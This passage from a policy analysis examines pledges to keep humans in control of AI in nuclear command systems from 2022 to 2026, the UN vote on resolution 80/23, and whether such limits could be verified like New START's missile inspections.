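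Trump was unusually direct about why cuts are difficult. On the morning of the summit, he told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that he added that a country needs only "about ten", but that deep cuts would be hard for him to make. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 stockpiled warheads, still nearly three times as many as China has now. On the flight home, he told Reuters that it was difficult for a country with 4,000 weapons to say it would give up half, and called the difficulty psychological (The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*).

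In his own statement, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it joins arms control. The omission could signal flexibility, or he may have left the demand out only because the text was short. Trump's story about the 2,000 weapons suggests that China still expects American cuts in return for any limit on its own forces.

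### Promises made between 2022 and 2024

In a joint paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to some of the warning and decision support that comes before a decision. But each government decides for itself which actions count as critical.

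Each of the three made this promise about its own forces and could withdraw it without consulting anyone. In January 2026 the Pentagon included a brief passage on nuclear forces in its new National Defense Strategy instead of publishing a full posture review. The latest full review is therefore still the one from 2022, written under former President Biden.

The US Congress put a related principle into law in December 2024, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The act made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement that people take deliberate action to carry out a president's decision. The policy protects the steps after a decision better than the steps before it, because a model that misinformed the president would not clearly violate it as long as officers still had to carry out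 the order. It is also weaker than a ban, because Congress attached no penalty to it. Its advantage over the 2022 promise is that a new president cannot remove it alone.

China made its promise in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The wording is narrower than the 2022 formula because it mentions only the decision, not what informs it.

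The Lima statement is the best evidence against the view that limits on AI in nuclear weapons require arms reductions. China and the United States had held one round of nuclear talks in November 2023, after which China declined to continue, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. The Pentagon estimated at the time that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. Xi thus accepted a sentence on human control while China was refusing to negotiate about its arsenal and expanding it quickly. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, but these are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, so the statement apparently did not require long technical negotiations either.

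### The UN resolution and the votes against it

In October 2025 Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted the draft that became resolution 80/23. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
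2. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not done so to publish policies affirming that their AI-equipped command systems would stay under human control and would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asked them to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice, without prejudice to national security.
3. It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in the UN's disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums.
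4. It put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

Assembly resolutions on disarmament are non-binding recommendations, despite the word "demanded". Paragraph 1 of the resolution applies to every nuclear command system, with or without AI, so it covers Russia's Perimeter, whose Soviet designers used no machine learning. Paragraph 2 applies only to systems that contain AI. The resolution doesn't define AI, so a state that counted only trained models as AI could exclude rule-based automation from any policy it published.

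None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, together with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The text's preamble quoted promises that Britain, France and the United States had made themselves.

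RSIS collected the reasons several of these governments gave. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for command systems, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan wanted the text to cover more risks, including those outside nuclear command, and complained that it did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose about them.

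The complaint about benefits is accurate in that the sponsors mentioned opportunities for AI only in nuclear disarmament, for example in helping to verify it. But paragraph 1 forbids no use of AI that remains under human control and oversight, so a government could support it and still buy better warning software. RSIS suspects that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. This seems likely, particularly for Britain and France, which had already accepted the principle.

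The Assembly's vote the same day on a companion resolution about military AI in general supports the same explanation. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. They were apparently willing to let the UN discuss AI in war, but not to let it make demands about their nuclear command. The United States opposed both resolutions. It had voted for a similar general resolution in 2024, under Biden, but now feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology, as Klare reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

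The companion resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). States have agreed only to discuss the subject. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step, held back by rivalry between the major powers and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

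### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. On 19 November, Trump and Xi discussed AI at a meeting in Shenzhen, separately from the talks with Putin.

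Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of the result in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" or, as he also put it, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He did not mention nuclear weapons when describing this agreement. He separately reported a "very robust discussion" about containing their growth, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

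Trump was vaguer, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology might be "too super". He gave no details about what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The proposal was still a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulating AI would help China win the race to develop it.

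The Chinese account supports only part of Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and does not mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, since a general principle of human control would include military uses. But if Washington later accused China of violating the understanding, the Chinese government could answer that it had never publicly accepted Bessent's version.

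Bessent's wording is wider than the Lima statement because it covers conventional operations, so it could help with some of the dangers that begin outside nuclear command. But it is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it, as an officer would be if he had ten seconds to approve a plan that software had written. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

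### What each promise covers

The table compares the five commitments. The 2026 row follows Bessent's description.

| Commitment | States covered | What people must control | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statements, 2022 | Each state for itself | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision | None |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
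| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | United States | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the decision | Congress can question officials |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | All nuclear-armed states, but not binding | Whole nuclear command systems, including decision support | Voluntary reports |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | United States and China | "Major military actions" | None announced |

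A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a trained model merges satellite and radar data and reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence. A language model then drafts three responses, and the president chooses one within six minutes. Officers check the order and launch the missiles.

This would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a person made the decision. It would also be consistent with Bessent's version of the 2026 understanding, and probably with the US statute, since people carried out the order. Its consistency with the 2022 formula depends on whether the models' work counts as critical to informing the decision and on how closely people supervised it. Resolution 80/23 would require human control and oversight of both models, but the Assembly defined neither term. A government could therefore automate almost everything the president saw and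 still keep most of these promises.

The promises also leave out many of the states that worry people most. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined any of them. These five states hold about half of the world's stockpiled warheads, and Russia alone holds about 45 per cent.

### Do the promises disprove the necessity claim?

Supporters of an early agreement on AI can fairly say that states did not need arms reductions to accept a minimum rule. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that the Lima statement showed major powers could agree on this subject, and urges Trump and Xi to reaffirm it and perhaps go further. Britain and France also cast doubt on the claim that reductions are necessary. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile the year before it promised to keep human control, and France is planning a larger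 arsenal, yet neither has withdrawn its commitment to human control.

Some of the promises have also outlasted the governments that made them. Britain changed its governing party in July 2024, and 17 months later the UN resolution still recorded the British position as long-standing policy. Nobody has renounced the Lima statement since Biden left office. Trump reached a similar understanding with Xi, even though his administration was hostile to international rules on AI and had reversed the US vote on military AI at the UN.

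A promise that survives a change of government may still fail in a crisis, and none of these promises has been tested by one in which a leader feared an imminent nuclear attack. A government can also break its promise without anyone noticing, because outsiders cannot see the software in a command post. If the Lima statement is still in force in 2040, that will show that neither government withdrew it, but not that both kept it. Someone who holds the necessity claim can therefore accept everything that has happened since 2022 and still expect these promises to fail.

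Critics can add that states gave up almost nothing by making these promises. No nuclear-armed state admits wanting a machine to decide on nuclear war, and Lin, who studies the subject closely, knew of no serious proposal to allow it. The main US advocates of automated launch are two analysts whose idea the government never adopted. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so it had little use for automated launch in 2024. The head of US Strategic Command could call AI integral to his command's mission without contradicting any US promise. No government is publicly known to have cancelled or redesigned a military programme because of one of these commitments.

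The votes on resolution 80/23 seem to support the critics, but they do not show whether nuclear-armed states objected to the rule or to the body in which it was proposed. The sponsors asked for more than human control of the final decision, and no nuclear-armed state agreed. But the sponsors also chose a body where states without nuclear weapons have a large majority, and Russia's stated objection concerned the forum. Finding out whether the real obstacle was how much the rule demanded would require proposing the same text in private talks among nuclear-armed states.

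The criticism that states give up nothing by pledging human control also goes too far. The Soviet Union wanted automation close to the launch decision and built Perimeter, and North Korea's 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system. Neither Russia nor North Korea has joined a pledge on human control. Russia objected to such wording at the 2026 NPT review conference, which it would have had little reason to do if the wording constrained no one, although its motive is unclear. A pledge that requires no change today can also become a constraint later. If a new missile cut the warning time to a few minutes, a future US government that wanted software to select the response would have to openly break a commitment to China and persuade Congress to change the law, or else act in secret. These obstacles would not stop a determined government, but its opponents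 could appeal to the commitment and the law.

The comparison between human control and arms reductions is also unfair in one respect. A government that affirms human control agrees to keep doing what it says it already does, while a government that agrees to a cut must give up weapons it has paid for. It is fairer to compare commitments of similar difficulty, and nuclear-armed states have made easy commitments and avoided difficult ones on both subjects. The easy ones include the declaration by the three leaders in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought, and the declaration by Biden and Xi that people must decide on nuclear use. But when a UN committee voted in October 2026 to call on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" on disarmament negotiations, by 150 to 7 with 25 abstentions, Russia and China voted against and the United States and France abstained,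 according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

The events since 2022 show that arms reductions are not necessary for the weakest kind of limit on AI in nuclear weapons systems. They cannot show whether states would accept a demanding limit, such as a ban on trained models that classify an event as an attack, without also cutting their arsenals. No government has accepted such a limit, and no major power has made large cuts in this period.

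The order of events also gives little reason to hope that agreement on AI will lead to arms control. When Biden and Xi met in Lima, it was unclear whether their statement would lead to further talks. Two years later, the United States and China had still not begun negotiations on their arsenals. The Shenzhen summit produced an understanding on AI and a promise of nuclear talks on the same day, but one did not necessarily cause the other, since both could have come from better relations between Washington and Beijing.

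Some Chinese thinking is consistent with this. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi endorsed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* explains that the United States prefers to go straight to specific problems, while China wants to settle the broader relationship first. The Chinese scholar Da Wei thought the phrase might be a first step out of this deadlock. If he is right, China may be willing to discuss both AI and nuclear weapons once it is satisfied with the relationship as a whole. A dispute over Taiwan could then end both discussions, just as a Taiwan dispute ended the nuclear talks that began in 2023.

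The promised "joint guardrails" could test better than anything so far whether limits on AI have to wait for arms reductions. Chatham House suggested that the two countries look beyond launch decisions and discuss how AI might contribute to escalation more generally, including how to handle its errors. China could also accept the word "informing" from the 2022 formula, which would extend its promise to some decision support. If Xi agreed to that in a published text while China was still filling its new silos, it would be much harder to argue that reductions have to come first. If the negotiators produced only another sentence about keeping people involved, the critics' complaint that these promises are easy to make would look stronger.

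## What arms control can and cannot verify about AI

Governments would more readily accept a demanding limit on AI in nuclear command if each could check whether the others were complying. Treaties have made this possible for missiles, but most of the methods they use would be hard to apply to software because they depend on missiles being large, few in number and slow to change.

### How New START checked missiles

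Under New START, Russia and the United States declared the locations, numbers and technical features of the weapons the treaty limited and kept this information in a database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number. Each side also told the other how many warheads were on each deployed missile, which no earlier arms control treaty had required, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out.

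The owner had to notify the other side when the data changed. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that this notice allowed the United States to use its "national technical means", satellites and other ways of observing from outside. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation.

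Inspectors then checked a sample of the declarations. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at sites with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design.

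The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Random sampling suits this standard because it is much more likely to detect large violations than small ones. If a state with 400 missiles secretly puts extra warheads on 20 of them, ten inspections that each check one missile at random have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95^10). If it cheats on 100 missiles, the chance is about 94 per cent.

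There would also be time to respond. FAS's *The Aftermath*, an analysis of New START's expiry, estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks but would need many months to add warheads to its submarines, because each submarine has to return to port.

### Applying the same steps to software

The table compares what inspectors did under New START with what they would have to do under a treaty banning any system that could order a nuclear launch without a human decision.

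| Step | New START | A ban on automated launch |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads | Every computer and program that could send or alter a launch order |
| Identify | A number for each missile and bomber | A digital fingerprint for each approved program |
| Inspect | The warheads on a chosen missile | The code, and every route by which an order could reach a missile |
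| Count | Warheads and launchers | Nothing useful, since one forbidden program is enough |
| Time needed to violate | Days to many months | Perhaps minutes, if the program is ready |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a computer was running the approved version without reading the program itself. But unlike a missile with an identifying number, a program can be in many places at once, so the fingerprint would show only what the inspected computer was running that day, not what other computers were running.

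Sampling would not help much either. A state that wanted a large advantage from extra warheads would have to put them on many missiles, but a single program in one command post could send orders to the whole force. Operators could also remove the program when inspectors announced a visit and restore it afterward, which they could not do with extra warheads on a hundred missiles.

Cheating would be harder than the comparison suggests. A military that wanted to rely on automated launch would first have to connect the software to sensors and communication links, test it and train people to maintain it. This could take years and leave contracts, exercises and potential defectors for a foreign intelligence service to find. Spies might detect such a project even if inspectors could not detect the software. Perry World House similarly argues, about AI agreements in general, that the speed of the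 technology matters less than the slower speed at which militaries can absorb it. But once the system existed, a state could switch it on during a crisis far faster than it could load warheads.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors could learn more if the host gave them access to the whole command system. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse such access. An agreement has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but the same information may help the other side win a war. If no level of access can expose cheating without giving away too much, the two sides will not reach a deal, even one that would benefit both.

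They express the problem as a model of two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches. Leaving out the discount the model applies to future gains, a deal without inspections can hold only if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the most that the deal can offer the state for complying.
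- G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed.
- k is the cost of the effort.

The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Some invented numbers illustrate how software differs from missiles, with S at 10 and G at 30 in both cases. A secret missile programme is slow, visible and expensive, so let λ be 0.05, τ be 0.5 and k be 1. The expected loss is 5.25 and the expected gain is 0.5, so the state complies. For software that is already written, let λ be 0.9, τ be 0.05 and k be 0. The expected loss is about 9 and the expected gain is 27, so the state cheats.

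Software may fit the model even less well, because Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful effort becomes visible at once, while an automated launch system might stay hidden for years. If the other side had only a 5 per cent chance of ever discovering it, the expected loss would fall to 0.5, and the deal would hold only if G was below about 0.6. So an unverified ban can work if the state hardly wants what it bans. This may be why nuclear-armed states have found it easy to promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

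States may have little incentive to automate in secret, because a hidden system for automatic retaliation cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Such a system could still appeal to leaders who want to be sure that retaliation would follow their deaths, but they would gain less from it than from a hidden force of missiles.

Inspections would raise τ, but they would also make the inspected state more vulnerable. To prove that no program can send a launch order, a state might have to show how its orders travel, how crews recognise a genuine order and which communication links have backups. An enemy could use that information to cut the state's leaders off from their forces.

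Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have a strong case only because the other side refuses the inspections that would satisfy them.

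### Technologies that look alike

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 weapon technologies on how easy it is to tell military versions from civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the versions are alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

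Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so states have been able to limit them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since a civilian plant can serve a weapons programme. But the technology is confined to a small part of the economy, so states have been able to accept intrusive inspections. Warships and aircraft are widespread but easy to recognise, and treaties on them rely mostly on observation from outside. Drones, cyber weapons and many space technologies are widespread, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where states have reached almost no agreements.

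They compare military with civilian uses. A rule on AI in nuclear command would also have to separate allowed military uses from forbidden ones, but their reasoning still applies, as three examples show.

Software for automated launch orders has no civilian equivalent and belongs to one small part of the armed forces. A command post that has it looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. These traits make it most similar to nuclear technology, for which states have accepted intrusive inspections. However, Vaynman and Volpe's measure of how widely a technology is used doesn't capture how sensitive a narrow use can be, and few things are more secret than a launch system. Inspectors would have the best chance of verifying a rule that applied to hardware, such as a switch that only a person can close.

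An early-warning classifier, a trained model that labels a sensor reading as an attack or something harmless, would be harder to inspect. A treaty might allow such a model only if officers also examined the original data. Inspectors could test the model by feeding it simulated launches, but they would learn which launches it missed, and therefore how to attack without setting off an alarm. The satellites and radars that supply its data may also support conventional forces, so the inspection would expose those too. The host could instead show that a separate sensor and a separate team of officers existed, without giving inspectors access to the software, but the inspectors would not learn whether those officers ever overruled the model.

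A planning assistant is well inside the dead zone. The language model that drafts options for a nuclear strike could be the same one that summarises supply reports for the army. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need records of what officers had asked it, and those records would contain the war plans. An officer could also consult a model on another network and copy the answer by hand.

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* accordingly recommends that states manage some of the risks through self-imposed limits. A government's own auditors could read records that are closed to foreign inspectors. Su and colleagues likewise expect much of the regulation to be domestic, with officials setting higher standards for nuclear uses even in classified programmes. But participants in the FAS (2025) workshop on nuclear command knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals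 to add AI, so a government would have to create these before it could carry out audits.

Decision support is the hardest use of AI to verify, and militaries are already adopting it. Few governments seem to want the use that is easiest to verify.

### Measures short of full verification

Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Such statements are now common, so most new proposals would make them more specific. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) call for clear red lines on the type and extent of AI that states use in nuclear systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle into operational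 safeguards. The table compares five measures that could partly meet these aims without full inspection of software.

| Measure | What it limits | How to check it | Does it need earlier arms cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical human action to launch | Software that launches by itself | Demonstrate the hardware | No, but slower forces lose less by accepting it |
| Ban on AI-directed attacks on NC3 | Attacks that no person ordered | Investigate after an attack | No, but plans for counterforce make it less attractive |
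| Exchanges on testing | Nothing directly, though errors may fall | Compare methods and results on shared tests | No |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Misreading an accident as an attack | Make regular test calls | No, the first US-Soviet hotline came in 1963 |
| Missile launch notifications | Alarm at test launches | Compare each notice with satellite data | No, the two sides agreed on them in 1988 |

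US law already protects the deliberate human action that carries out a president's decision. A treaty could require every party to protect that action, for example with a physical key that a crew member has to turn to complete a circuit. A software update could not change the key. New START provided for exhibitions at which one side showed the other a weapon's features, and governments could exhibit a launch console in the same way. An exhibition would prove that the key existed, but it could not rule out another wire that bypassed it. Negotiators could at least agree on a good design in the technical talks on "firebreaks" that Kimball proposes.

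The treaty would also have to specify where in the launch chain a human must act. Perimeter, which has duty officers in a bunker, would pass if the treaty required one human action anywhere in the chain, but would probably fail if it required a crew to act at each missile. Neither rule would help if the crew was acting on a false assessment that software had produced.

Su and colleagues propose a related ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, such as drones that carry a nuclear warhead and choose their own targets. They think no such system is in operation yet. To stop states from relabelling their weapons as conventional, they suggest that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either kind of warhead. That would also restrict conventional drones that militaries want, so the ban would be much harder to agree on. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a narrower bill,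 which would have prohibited spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents US and Chinese views of possible rules, by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and wanted both governments to use the same definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

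Violations of this rule would be very hard to detect, because a victim that finds hostile code in its command system can rarely tell whether an officer or another program gave the order. A ban on all cyberattacks against NC3 would be easier to check, because the victim would not have to establish who decided. The victim would still have to distinguish an attack from spying, which often begins with the same intrusion. Militaries that plan counterforce strikes would resist the wider ban, since they may want to disable an enemy's command system at the start of a war. Changing those plans would do more to win their support than a proportional cut in warheads.

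Governments could compare how they test AI for unusual inputs, false alarms and failures under attack, without describing the systems. Each would benefit if the others' warning systems made fewer mistakes. Su and colleagues compare such cooperation with past work on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Perry World House notes that companies already publish some of their standards and testing practices, so governments could refer to these without revealing a classified programme. However, nobody could confirm that a state applied the same tests to its real systems, and its choice of tests might reveal which failures worried its engineers.

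Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. A call could not stop an exchange that fast, but it could help leaders decide afterwards whether to retaliate, provided the other side answers and they believe what it tells them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that does answer may also need hours to find out what its own software did.

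The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) reports that support for launch notifications, data sharing and crisis lines grew at the NPT conference even though disarmament had stalled. Fifty countries backed a Swiss statement on such measures, and the United States and Britain joined a separate group that called for them. The institute has a stake in such measures because it promotes its own crisis communication system, CATALINK.

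Advance notice of a launch does not restrict AI, but it makes a false alarm about that launch less dangerous, whether a person or a model is judging the data. The notice has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway announced a research rocket in advance, but the Russian radar crews never received the notice and reported a possible missile attack. Software could pass on notices automatically and match them with sensor readings, but it should not dismiss every launch that matches a notice, because an attacker could disguise a strike as an announced test.

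### Satellites in place of inspectors

Arms control may also use AI as a tool. FAS thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases any time soon. An FAS analyst and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed "Cooperative Technical Means" instead. States would agree to let each other use national or commercial satellites to count missile launchers and track the number and location of heavy bombers.

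Satellites can be more useful when the country being monitored cooperates. Under the 1991 START treaty, for example, Russia had to open the roofs of its mobile launcher shelters on request so that US satellites could look inside. AI could compare thousands of such images, count the launchers and flag changes for an analyst. This would be far easier than finding launchers that a country was trying to hide.

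Satellite monitoring would work best for launchers and worst for warheads. FAS estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. Satellite images would show the same silos and trucks before and after, although they might also show unusual activity while crews did the work. Satellites also cannot count warheads in a bunker or missiles inside a factory.

Using national technical means, without any inspections, the United States judged that Russia "may have exceeded" New START's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. FAS cites this as evidence of how capable these methods are, but it also shows their limits, because the US government could not say whether the violation had happened. Inspectors looking inside a few missiles would have reduced the doubt.

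Satellites would not help enforce a rule on software inside a command post. They might also make some states more anxious about their weapons, since an AI system that can count mobile launchers is partway to being able to target them. One solution would be to count the launchers at agreed times and then let them drive away, so that the other side would learn how many there were but not where they would be the next day. A state might still refuse if it believed its rival could follow the launchers afterwards.

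### Whether reductions build habits of disclosure

A missile treaty cannot verify software directly, but it might help in other ways. Under a treaty, both governments would employ people who know how to inspect sensitive sites, keep official channels open and accustom their militaries to giving each other information. Experience with one missile treaty carries over to the next. The two governments adapted New START's rules from those in START and, according to the Congressional Research Service, wanted them to be simpler and less costly.

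There is less evidence that the experience carries over to other subjects. The best example is a 2013 agreement between Russia and the United States on a communications link for cyber incidents. They used the nuclear risk reduction centres set up in the 1980s, through which they already exchanged arms control notifications. The centres made the link easier to create, but the link did not stop Russia from hacking US political organisations three years later.

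Su and colleagues suggest two U.S.-Soviet agreements as models for rules on military AI, a 1972 one on incidents at sea and a 1989 one on dangerous military activities. Neither is clear evidence of spillover. The two governments signed the 1972 agreement one day before their first limits on strategic missiles, so experience carrying out one could not have done much to shape the other. The 1989 agreement fits the idea better because it followed the intermediate-range missile treaty and its inspections. But relations were improving quickly on almost every subject at the time, which could explain both the treaty and the 1989 agreement.

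The recent record fits the theory less well. Russia and the United States have no joint understanding on AI in nuclear weapons, despite decades of inspecting and notifying each other. China has never let foreign inspectors count its nuclear missiles, but it reached understandings with the United States on human control in 2024 and, by the US account, again in 2026. A history of disclosure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a simple promise of this kind. These promises required no verification, so inspections might still help with a more demanding rule.

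States can also stop disclosing information quickly. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. After Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, the United States withheld its own. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START and earlier treaties with making the security environment more predictable, but that predictability ended with the war in Ukraine. FAS adds that funding cuts at the State Department and two other US agencies have left the government less able to carry out a new agreement.

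Conflict over one issue can spread to others as easily as cooperation can. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union often kept nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. Russia now rejects that separation, and FAS thinks China takes a similar view. A channel that covered both missiles and AI might therefore close because of an unrelated dispute.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues instead that domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms agreements between adversaries possible by creating uncertainty. States that had relied on informal understandings then choose lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception risk agreements with intensive verification. If she is right, a change of leadership may do more to make an agreement on AI possible than earlier arms cuts. Since the United States and China now rely on informal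 understandings about AI, their first formal agreement would probably have little verification.

A new missile treaty could still make launch controls easier to inspect. If inspectors were already visiting a base, the hosts could show them the launch console and its human-operated switch with little extra effort, and would already have procedures for covering up what the visitors should not see. Because this benefit would come from the inspections, a freeze with inspections would also provide it, but unilateral cuts would not.
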